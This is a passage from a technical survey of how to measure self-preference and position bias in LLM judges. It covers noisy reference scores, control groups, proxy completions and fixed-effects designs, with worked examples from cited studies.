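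Chen and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 2.1 for the 14-billion one. However, part of this difference may arise because the smaller model is poor at judging quality. A judge that picks at random, the pairwise equivalent of one whose slope is near zero, gives itself 50% of the wins. If such a judge is a very weak model and the panel gives it only 8%, it could get a DBG score of 42 without favoring its own answers.

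For the same reason, equal DBG scores can mean different things:

| Judge | Opponent | Own win rate, by the judge | Own win rate, by the panel | DBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 4.8 |

Llama could have reached 12.4% by reversing the panel's verdict at random on about 6% of the pairs, because nearly all such mistakes would help the weaker side. Random mistakes cannot explain the DeepSeek model's score, since they would only pull 49.0% towards 50%. The DBG score also shrinks as the quality gap grows. With a = 0.4, it is about 10 points when the answers are equally good and under 4 when q = 2. Comparisons between judges are therefore safest when the panel gives them similar win rates.

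The panel's judgments need to be checked against human ones. On 100 prompts answered by two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the panel is reliable. But the panel and the annotators disagreed on 26 of the 100 pairs, which gives the 3-point difference a standard error of about 5 points. The check is too small to rule out a panel error as large as the DBG scores of the bigger models. Since both models were Llama models, it also cannot show whether the panel favours one developer over another.

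Roytburg and colleagues object to references built from other models' labels for a different reason. These labels don't separate harmful from legitimate self-preference, so the practical effect of the measured bias remains unclear.

### Matching answers by a panel's score

Yang and colleagues use a panel of models to find pairs of equally good answers, so that a judge's consistent preference within those pairs must come from something other than quality. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. The panel, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.

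Each model then judges pairs that contain one of its own answers, in both orders, and the researchers measure the share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times. They also take equal pairs by other models, name one answer in each pair the target, and measure how often the judge picks the target both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target | Self-preference |
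|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable preference for either. The small Llama model looks impartial only because it almost always changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Yang and colleagues screen out such judges by testing them on 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models picked the better answer in at least 80% of these pairs. Of these models, six had a self-preference above 0.08, four were below −0.08 and three were in between.

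Subtracting the second rate does not remove the judge's general preference for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By their definition, the set of comparison pairs includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that consistently prefers the longer answer picks the target in one case and not in the other. So the second rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will therefore still get a high self-preference score.

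The three studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to. Yang and colleagues find no clear relation between a model's quality and its self-preference. They use pairs the panel rated equal, which excludes any quality differences the panel can detect. Chen and colleagues find less self-preference in larger models, using the DBG score, which covers all pairs and also picks up the random errors of weak judges. The study of checkable tasks finds more harmful self-preference in stronger models, and measures it only on questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

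The effect of reasoning also differs. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes slightly raised self-preference on Yang and colleagues' pairs of equally good answers. This is probably because reasoning can expose an error in a calculation, but equally good answers contain no decisive error to find.

### How a noisy reference creates a false bias

Human and panel scores both contain errors. Over thousands of completions, random errors cancel out in the averages but not in the regression's slope, which is enough to make the regression show self-preference where none exists.

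Suppose the judge has no self-preference and its own completions are truly better than the control group's by D. The judge's score rises by b for every point of true quality, so it scores its own completions higher by bD. Let r be the reliability of the reference within each group, the share of the variation in the reference's scores that reflects real differences in quality rather than noise.

1. The noise averages out within each group, so the reference shows the correct gap, D.
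2. The noise also spreads the individual reference scores apart, while the judge's scores do not follow it. The fitted slope is therefore br, which is flatter than b.
3. The regression expects a gap of brD from quality, but the judge's actual gap is bD.
4. It assigns the difference to self-preference:

false bias = bD − brD = b(1 − r)D.

With a perfect reference, r = 1 and the false bias is zero. If the judge's own completions are worse than the others, D is negative and the judge appears biased against itself.

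The ratings from Spiliopoulou and colleagues give an idea of the size. Their raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of three:

r = 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54.

With b = 0.8 and D = 0.10, the false bias is 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.037, larger than the 0.02 that can change the ranking of two leading models.

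This is only an illustration. Alpha approximates r at best, because it describes agreement over all completions and not within each group. The value of D is an assumption, and a generous one for scores as crowded as these. A gap of 0.054 would be enough to produce a false bias of 0.02. The result also depends heavily on the dimension:

| Dimension | Alpha | Reliability of three raters | False bias if b = 0.8 and D = 0.10 |
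|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.022 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.022 |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.034 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.052 |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.052 |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.054 |

Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that alpha can be misleadingly low when most ratings are the same, and that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. That is a fair defence of the raters, but it supports the regression less, because the regression depends on differences between completions. If nearly every completion gets full marks, the raters will agree often even when their scores barely distinguish the few that differ.

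Some of the study's results fit this explanation. The estimates were positive for strong models such as GPT-4o and negative for the weak Llama 3 8B, and removing the weakest models, which should shrink D, slightly lowered the estimates for the others. But GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured itself although it is an older model, and Llama 3 8B's estimate was most negative for faithfulness, where D was close to zero. Noise may explain part of the measured self-preference, but probably not all of it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that variability among raters can inflate their estimates.

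Replacing the human scores with an LLM panel's, as they did in one of their checks, does not solve the problem, because a panel's scores contain errors too. Neither does matching answers by score. When two groups differ by D in true quality, answers with the same noisy score still differ by (1 − r)D on average, where r is the score's reliability. In Yang and colleagues' data, the scores that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the width of the window for "equal" answers. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.66, so their average has a reliability of about 0.79 by the Spearman-Brown formula. About a fifth of any true gap would then remain in the matched pairs.

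### Correcting for the noise

The direct remedy is to collect more ratings. With an alpha of 0.28, going from three raters to six raises the reliability to 0.70 and cuts the false bias in the example from 0.037 to 0.024. Twelve raters cut it to 0.014. Getting it below 0.005 would take about 39, so adding raters is too expensive to be the only remedy for small effects. If the reference is a panel of models, the additional scores have to come from different models, because a model asked twice tends to repeat its mistakes.

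An errors-in-variables correction takes less work. It estimates r from completions that several people have rated, then divides the fitted slope by r. In the example, the fitted slope is 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43, and dividing by 0.54 restores the true slope of 0.8. The quality gap then accounts for 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which is the judge's entire gap, so the false bias disappears.

Any error in the estimate of r carries over into the correction, so the correction should come with a sensitivity analysis that repeats the calculation for a range of plausible values. In the same example, assuming r = 0.7 leaves a false bias of about 0.02, while assuming r = 0.4 produces one of about −0.03. If the bias estimate keeps its sign over the whole plausible range, noise in the reference is unlikely to explain it.

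Subtracting the human gap is a quick check. It fits no slope, so noise does not affect it, but ignoring the slope gives it an error of −0.02 here, compared with +0.037 for the regression. When the slope b is below 1, the two errors have opposite signs, so the true self-preference lies between the two results. If both results are clearly positive, the judge probably favours itself.

### Biases that the judge and the reference share

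Collecting more ratings doesn't remove an error that every rater makes. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to any completion with bullet points, and only its own completions have them. If the human raters ignore bullet points, the judge's measured excess favour is 0.05. If they also add 0.05, the measured excess is zero (with a slope of 1), even though the judge has not changed. If they add 0.08, the judge seems to be biased against itself by 0.03.

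A negative estimate can therefore arise because the reference overrates the judge's own answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 over-corrects when it judges its own work, but its negative estimate could also arise if GPT-5 and Gemini, which serve as the reference, overrate Claude's style. The answers they rate as equal to Claude's would then be better than Claude's, and Claude would be right to prefer them.

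Panels are particularly at risk of sharing the judges' biases because the models are often related. Both panel studies tried to keep the judges under test separate from the panel, but each panel includes a Gemini model and each set of judges includes Gemma models, both developed by Google. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, both methods will understate Gemma's self-preference.

Chen and colleagues assume that the members' biases are small or scattered around zero, so that they average out. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails because LLM judges share training data and tastes. They call such a common influence a shared confounder. Averaging reduces only the errors private to each judge. If the standard deviation is 0.6 for the private errors and 0.3 for the shared error, going from 3 judges to 20 cuts the private part from 0.35 to 0.13 but leaves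 the shared part at 0.3.

One of their experiments shows that the judges on a panel can often make the same mistake. The judges received a correct reference answer and, instead of a solution to grade, only a phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority of the panel accepted the phrase as correct 67% of the time.

CARE is designed to separate quality from the shared confounders without human labels. It splits the correlations among the judges' scores into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. It then treats one factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small models on 12 public datasets. It reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. That largest reduction was on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the improvement over a simple average was about 9%. On a set of peer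 reviews, one of the other hidden factors correlated with review length at 0.49, which suggests that the judges shared a response to length.

By default, the version of CARE for continuous scores treats the strongest shared factor as quality. If all the judges respond more to length than to quality, it will label length as quality and remove the wrong factor. Agreement among the judges can't show that the factor they share is quality. When the judges might share such a bias, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

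### Whether human preference is the truth or a target

When a judge and human raters share a bias, its seriousness depends on what the human ratings represent. One view is that the ratings define quality. A chatbot's answer is meant to serve its reader, so if readers like bullet points, an answer with bullet points is better for them, and a judge that shares the preference is therefore accurate. The definition of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* fits this view because it doesn't allow for human annotators being wrong.

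The opposing view is that human ratings are fallible evidence of quality. A reader may prefer a confident medical answer to a correct one, and a judge that imitates the reader repeats the mistake. Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe the reference as something "we want to imitate", but also allow that LLM judges may be more accurate than people and call for a more objective measure of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses tasks with checkable answers because either preference can be reasonable on subjective ones.

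The first position is sound for a judge used to predict which answer users will choose, because the users' choice is the outcome of interest. It is much weaker for a judge of facts, code or safety, where an answer can please every rater and still be wrong, so a human reference can hide the errors that matter most.

When some prompts have a checkable answer, researchers can measure how much self-preference the human ratings hide. They estimate self-preference on those prompts twice, once against human ratings of correctness and once against the answer key, using the same scale and the correction for noise both times. If the judge's excess favour is 0.02 against the human ratings and 0.05 against the key, the raters share 0.03 of the judge's error. Researchers can make the same comparison for a panel with little extra work once the key exists.

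## Building a control group of completions that the bias cannot touch

A reference score measures how good a completion is, and a control group shows how the judge scores completions of that quality when the bias cannot affect the scores. In the table of four averages, the control group was every completion the judge had not written. That is a sensible start, but such a group can fail in four ways.

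### Four conditions

The control group must contain no completions that the bias can affect. Suppose a researcher compares a judge's average score for its own completions with its average for all nine models in a study, including itself. One ninth of the self-preference then ends up in the control average, so a true self-preference of 0.09 is measured as 0.08. In pairwise judging, the safe controls are comparisons between two answers by other models. Yang and colleagues built their baseline from such pairs, using only answers rated about as good as the judge's own.

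That restriction also helps meet another condition, that the control group should match the judge's own completions in quality and in how hard they are to judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had to deal with a mismatch in difficulty. Twelve models judged one another's responses against yes-or-no criteria. For the criteria that a response failed, they measured how often the judge passed it anyway. They then divided the judge's rate for its own responses by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

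On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion is a test that the program must pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15. But GPT-5 is good at programming. A weak model's program may not run at all, while GPT-5's may fail on one unusual input, which any judge could miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratio within each group:

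| Judge | All programs | Accuracy 0.5–0.6 (hardest) | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference persists when difficulty is held constant. The table supports this for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all but the easiest programs. The evidence is less clear for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio on the hardest programs has a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.84. The ratios also don't show how often judges pass failures. For example, a judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20.

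The two groups also need to overlap in quality. Otherwise, estimating how the judge would score an unrelated completion as good as its own requires extrapolation. Suppose the control completions have reference scores from 0.5 to 0.7 and the judge's own all have 0.9. Apart from any self-preference, the judge's score rises with the reference score at a slope of 0.8 up to 0.7 and 1.2 above it. The regression's slope comes only from the control completions, so the predicted rise between 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The actual rise is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the estimate of self-preference is 0.08 too high.

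HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, is a real case of poor overlap. GPT-5 scored 0.712 on it, and the best model from another family, Qwen3 235B, scored 0.605. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with unrelated models from the same third of the ranking, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, but the two models it was compared with still scored more than 0.1 lower. Three other judges' ratios crossed 1: Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, Gemma 3 12B's fell from 1.03 to 0.99, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13.

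Finally, the control group should be free of the tested feature. In a test of self-preference, the feature usually gets in through completions by a related model, which may share the judge's habits of wording. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 11.91 times as likely to pass a failed test for its relative GPT-oss-120B as for an unrelated model. Pombal and colleagues left relatives out of the control group. If they had added GPT-oss-120B to the ten unrelated models, the control average would have risen from 1 to (10 + 11.91)/11 = 1.99, and GPT-5's self-preference ratio would have fallen by half, from 20.15 to about 10.

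Matching quality can conflict with excluding related models. On HealthBench, the model closest to GPT-5 in quality was GPT-oss-120B, which also let the most bias into the control group. A list of product lines will miss some related models, because developers train models on one another's output. Pombal and colleagues call the definition of relatedness an open question. The practical solution is to report the result with and without each model suspected of being related.

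### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control group for pairwise judging, called the evaluator quality baseline, to match the difficulty of each comparison. The judge compares its own answer with an opponent's, and an answer key or a panel of models determines which is better.

Let s be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. It comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers. Let a be the share of prompts on which the judge's own answer is the better one. Two averages describe the judge:

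- legitimate self-preference, L, is the average of s over the prompts where its own answer is better
- illegitimate self-preference, I, is the average of s over the prompts where its own answer is worse

The judge's overall bias is the average of s minus a, the share of votes it has earned. Splitting the average into the two kinds of prompt gives

bias = (1 − a) × I − a × (1 − L).

The first term is credit the judge gave itself without earning it, and the second is credit it earned but withheld. The two invented judges from the discussion of answer keys show why the terms should stay apart:

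| | a | L | I | Unearned credit | Withheld credit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| Weak judge | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 |

The weak judge has more than twice the overall bias because it has three times as many bad answers of its own to vote for, even though it is less likely to vote for any given one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study I alone.

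A high value of I is still not evidence of favouritism, because the judge may not know which answer is right. A judge that tossed a coin would have an I of 0.50. The baseline measures how the same judge votes on the same prompts when its own answer isn't there:

1. Keep the prompts on which the judge's answer lost to the opponent's.
2. For each prompt, find other models whose answers also lost to that opponent's answer. This is outcome matching, and the answers it finds are the proxy completions.
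3. Show the judge the same prompt and the same opponent's answer, with a proxy completion in place of its own. If there are several proxies, test them all and average the votes.
4. Subtract the vote for the proxy from the vote for the judge's own answer, which gives a difference d for each prompt.
5. Test whether the average of d is above zero, with a paired t-test: t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √n), where n is the number of prompts.

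Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.60 and for two wrong proxies with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The proxies average 0.50, so d = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If d averages 0.10 over 50 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.035 and t is 2.8, which is statistically significant.

Much of the control comes from pairing the votes, which differ only in whether the judge's own answer or the proxy faces the opponent. Both votes concern the same prompt, so its difficulty affects them equally. The opponent's answer is also the same, so a judge that favors its style votes against both its own answer and the proxy.

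### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 pairs across 16 models and nine datasets. They reran four earlier studies: the checkable tasks of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, the panel comparisons of Chen and colleagues, the news summaries of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, and an experiment by Mahbub and Feng that disguised authorship by paraphrasing. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

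Four results show how much the judges differed. The excess is in percentage points, and the vote for the proxy can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Dataset | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for the proxy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU (exam questions) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
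| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The Qwen result comes from only 50 failed questions, but the excess was positive against each of seven opponents, from 9.5 points against Gemma 2 2B to 33.6 against Phi-3.5 Mini. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference disappears, because it voted for other models' losing answers nearly as often as for its own.

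The paper's text and tables disagree in places, and the figures here come from the tables. In the text, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 49% to 3.2% on AlpacaEval, but in the table it falls from 39.1% to 6.8%. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, five of eleven judges are at or below zero in the text, compared with seven in the table.

The 10.4% figure also needs care because it appears to be an average of percentage reductions, in which a judge whose excess falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On MATH-500 the average reduction was 98.8%, even though Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20.0 points, down from 54.1. Llama 3.3 70B went from 21.4 points to −3.8, which counted as a reduction of 118%. Judges with negative results like this offset the ones that still favoured themselves. In their summary for general readers on the conference website, Roytburg and colleagues describe 89.6%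 as the share of reported instances without true self-preference, which can't be right if half of the findings stay significant.

The control also changes which judges look worst. On the programming tasks of MBPP-Plus, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own failed programs 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the eleven judges. After the control it had the highest excess, at 10.3 points, so its low raw rate would have misled someone choosing a judge for code.

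Comparing against a control group can even reverse a conclusion about a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues let five judges reason before voting. On MMLU, reasoning raised four judges' votes for their own wrong answers, but the excess over the proxies fell for all five. On MATH-500, the excess rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with reasoning covered many more failed problems, so the results with and without reasoning are not strictly comparable. They found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference, and these figures don't justify a stronger claim.

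### Whether the proxies are a fair match

Outcome matching guarantees that both answers lost to the same opponent, but not that they lost by the same margin. An impartial judge might vote according to quality, using the function σ from the DBG score. If its own answer is 2 units worse than the opponent's, it votes for that answer with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If the proxy is only 0.5 units worse, the judge votes for it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The excess is then −26 percentage points, even though the judge is unbiased.

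This can happen even with an answer key. Two wrong answers to an exam question are equally wrong, but one may come with more convincing reasoning. A small model's proxies will often be wrong answers by larger models, whose reasoning is probably more convincing, so the small model's excess will come out too low. A large model's proxies will often be less convincing than its own answer, so its excess will come out too high. The MMLU results fit this pattern, with an excess of 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points from the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to the largest. Larger models may favour themselves more, or their wrong answers may just be more persuasive.

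As one of several checks, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its proxies. The correlation was 0.85, and the points lay close to the line of equality. So the proxies are generally about as good as the judges, although a correlation of that size allows for considerable gaps in individual cases.

They also repeated the analysis on the three datasets with answer keys, first using only proxies with the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only the two proxy models closest to it in overall accuracy. The restriction to similar models is the better test of the persuasion problem:

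| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two most similar models | Standard error of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

All three judges keep a positive excess in every column, but when the proxies are similar models, only Qwen2.5-72B is about two standard errors above zero. Part of the large judges' excess may therefore come from weaker proxies. Roytburg and colleagues report that only two of the eleven judges changed sign between these analyses, but their table shows four, all fairly close to zero. The averages for all proxies also don't match the main results. Gemma 2 27B is at −6.8 here but was slightly positive on each of the three datasets. The check is better evidence that some large judges favour themselves than it is for any exact figure.

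Leaving out proxies from the judge's own family made little difference, which is reassuring for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that make up most of the judges. It is less reassuring for GPT judges, for which Pombal and colleagues found by far the strongest family effects.

GPT-4's −22.8 needs another explanation. An unequal margin of defeat can make a judge vote for the proxy more often than for its own answer, but guessing alone would give the proxy 50% of the votes, and GPT-4 gave it 70%. GPT-4 must have preferred something in those summaries. The label "worse" came from GPT-5.2, the gold judge on this task, so the two models disagreed about most of the pairs. The proxies were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all much newer than GPT-4, and GPT-4 may have been right to prefer their summaries. GPT-5.2 is also related to GPT-4. If it overrated GPT-4's summaries, only the very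 poor ones would have lost, while the proxies would have lost with decent ones. In either case, the negative figure reflects a bad match between GPT-4's summaries and the proxies', and should not count as evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

Strong judges pose a different problem because they produce few failures to study. Qwen2.5-72B had 20 usable failures on MATH-500 and 50 on MMLU, compared with 144 and 210 for Llama 3.2 3B. If d has a standard deviation of 0.25, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power can detect an excess of about 4 points with 210 failures, 9 points with 50 and 14 points with 20. A moderate bias in the best judges can therefore go undetected. Harder prompts would produce more failures, but the test would then measure the judge's bias on those prompts.

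Roytburg and colleagues also argue that uncertainty, not favouritism, drives the votes. They measured the entropy of the votes on failed prompts, which is highest when the judge is undecided between the answers and lowest when it is sure. Judges that were uncertain about their own answers were also uncertain about the proxies, with a correlation of 0.85. However, entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favours. A judge that votes for itself with probability 0.7 and for the proxy with probability 0.3 has the same entropy in both cases, despite an excess of 40 points.

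### The same text before another judge

All of these controls give the same judge a different text, so they can't guarantee that the two texts are equally good. The alternative is to have a model that didn't write the completion score the same text. Since both judges read the same words, the text's quality, length or difficulty alone can't explain a difference in their scores.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used this control to study how models treat corrections to their own drafts. A model wrote a draft for a prompt with strict requirements, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. A program confirmed that the draft broke a requirement and that a small edit would fix it without breaking another. That model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family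 made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit, and each made the decision three times.

If authors defend their own drafts, they should reject good edits more often than other models do:

| Author | Drafts | Author rejects | Other model rejects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
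| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

The overall gap has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that authors defend their drafts. The four authors rejected edits at almost the same rate, and nearly all the variation is in the other models' rates. Guey and Bougault conclude that Llama 3.3 70B's drafts happened to go to strict reviewers, which made Llama look unusually open to correction. Changing the judge removed the difference in quality but introduced a difference in strictness.

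Differences in strictness between families would cancel out of the overall gap if every family reviewed as many drafts as it wrote and drew drafts of similar difficulty. The families wrote between 13 and 34 usable drafts each, so these differences may not have cancelled here. Guey and Bougault recommend having all the non-author families judge each draft, which would show how strict each model is with text by others. The author also had the earlier conversation in its context, while the reviewer did not. Giving the draft to the author's own model in a new conversation as well would separate the effect of that context from the effect of authorship.

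The study also classified the reasons authors gave for rejecting edits. In 38 of 39 rejections, the author named a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling the rhyme of a limerick, and in the other it simply preferred the original. This is weak evidence of impartiality, because a model that favors its own draft can also find a flaw to name, and the study did not classify the other models' reasons for comparison.

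Its null result covers four mid-range models and small, checkable edits. The result may not hold for self-preference in judging whole answers, which leaves much more room for taste.

### One effect for each completion

Changing the text leaves a difference in quality, and changing the judge leaves a difference in strictness. A study in which several models judge one another can do both at once and remove both differences. The regression for this is

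judge's score = δⱼ + κ_c + γⱼ × own + ε.

Here δⱼ is the judge's general leniency and γⱼ its self-preference, as in the equation from Spiliopoulou and colleagues. The new term κ_c is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each completion c. It absorbs anything that shifts that completion's score equally across all judges, such as its quality, its length or the difficulty of its prompt. This extension is an inference from the designs above, and none of those studies fits the equation in this form.

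Suppose models A, B and C, from unrelated families, each write a completion and score all three:

| Judge | A's completion | B's completion | C's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| C | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

C wrote neither A's completion nor B's, so it can serve as the control for A's comparison of the two:

(4.4 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 4.1) = 0.2.

This is the same calculation as in the table of four averages, with judge C in place of the human raters. The same steps give a self-preference of 0 for B and 0.1 for C. B is the strictest judge, but that doesn't affect the results.

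Three judges are the minimum. With only A and B, each would have to serve as the control for the other:

(4.4 − 4.0) − (3.9 − 3.7) = 0.2.

This 0.2 is the sum of A's self-preference and B's. All of it could be A's, or each could have 0.1, and more prompts would not show how it is split. The three judges should also come from three different model families. If C came from A's family and favoured A's completion by 0.1, A's self-preference would appear 0.1 lower than it is.

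In the data from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, each completion would need a constant for each of the six quality dimensions, and the equation would have to keep the family term. If every judge scores every completion and the equation has no reference score, constants for the completions give the same estimates of self-preference as constants for the models that wrote them. Completion constants make a difference when scores are missing, because a judge may then have seen an easier or better selection of a model's work.

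The equation's main advantage is that it needs no reference score, so it avoids the false bias that a noisy reference creates. But it assumes that all judges respond to quality with the same slope, which isn't true of real judges.

On HealthBench, the estimate of GPT-5's self-preference can more than double depending on which judges serve as the control. Pombal and colleagues published how far each judge's score for each model lay from the panel's, after subtracting the judge's average deviation. GPT-5 placed itself 4.6 points above the panel on a 100-point scale. The ten judges from other families placed it 4.8 points below the panel on average, which suggests a self-preference of 9.4 points. But seven of those ten underrated GPT-5 and overrated the much weaker Gemma 3 4B, as judges with a flat slope would. The other three, Qwen3 235B and the two Claude models, placed GPT-5 0.8 points above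 the panel. Using only these three as the control reduces the estimate to 3.8 points.

Fitting a separate slope for each judge again requires a measure of quality, either human scores or the judges' consensus. A simpler precaution is to use control judges that separate good completions from bad ones about as sharply as the judge under test.

In the same HealthBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own responses 1.5 points higher than the panel did. The control shows that this gap isn't evidence of self-preference, because GPT-5, which didn't write the responses, rated them 2.0 points higher than the panel did.

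## Position bias, where every answer has a position

Position bias has no ready-made control group in pairwise judging, because every answer comes either first or second. Comparing the answers that came first with those that came second doesn't help much, since the better answers may have come first more often.

The control therefore has to be the same pair in the other order. Swapping the answers changes only their positions, not the texts, their authors or the gap in quality. This makes the swap a cleaner control than the proxy completions used in tests of self-preference, and it requires only one more call to the judge.

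### Separating the slot from the answer

Let q be how strongly the judge prefers answer X to answer Y for their content, and p how strongly it prefers whichever answer stands first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing X divided by the probability of choosing Y. Then the log-odds of choosing X are

- q + p when X stands first
- q − p when X stands second

If X wins 80% of the time when it stands first and 60% when it stands second, the calculation is:

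1. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
2. Half their difference is the slot preference, p = 0.49.
3. Half their sum is the preference for the content, q = 0.90.
4. Without the slot preference, X would win σ(0.90) = 71% of the time.

A negative p means the judge favors the second slot. q measures the judge's own preference between the two answers, so it includes any bias toward length or style.

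The same p can have a large or a small effect, depending on how close the two answers are. With p fixed at 0.49:

| q | X wins when first | X wins when second | Lean to the first slot | Winner changes after a swap | Winner changes on a repeat in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 53% | 47% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 44% | 40% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 10 points | 23% | 22% |
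| 4 | 99% | 97% | 2 points | 4% | 4% |

Tests of this judge will show a heavy bias on close pairs and almost none on clear cases. The judge in the table gives verdicts that vary at random. A judge with no randomness would change its verdict after every swap when q is between −0.49 and 0.49, and never outside that range.

One estimate of p doesn't depend on how close the pairs are. Count the pairs on which the judge chose the first slot in both orders, and those on which it chose the second slot in both orders. In this model the ratio of the two counts is e²ᵖ, whatever the value of q, so

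p = ½ ln(first slot both times / second slot both times).

In the example, the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which again gives p = 0.49. The formula assumes that p is the same for every pair and that the two verdicts are independent draws, so it fails for a judge with no randomness.

### Lean, inconsistency and noise

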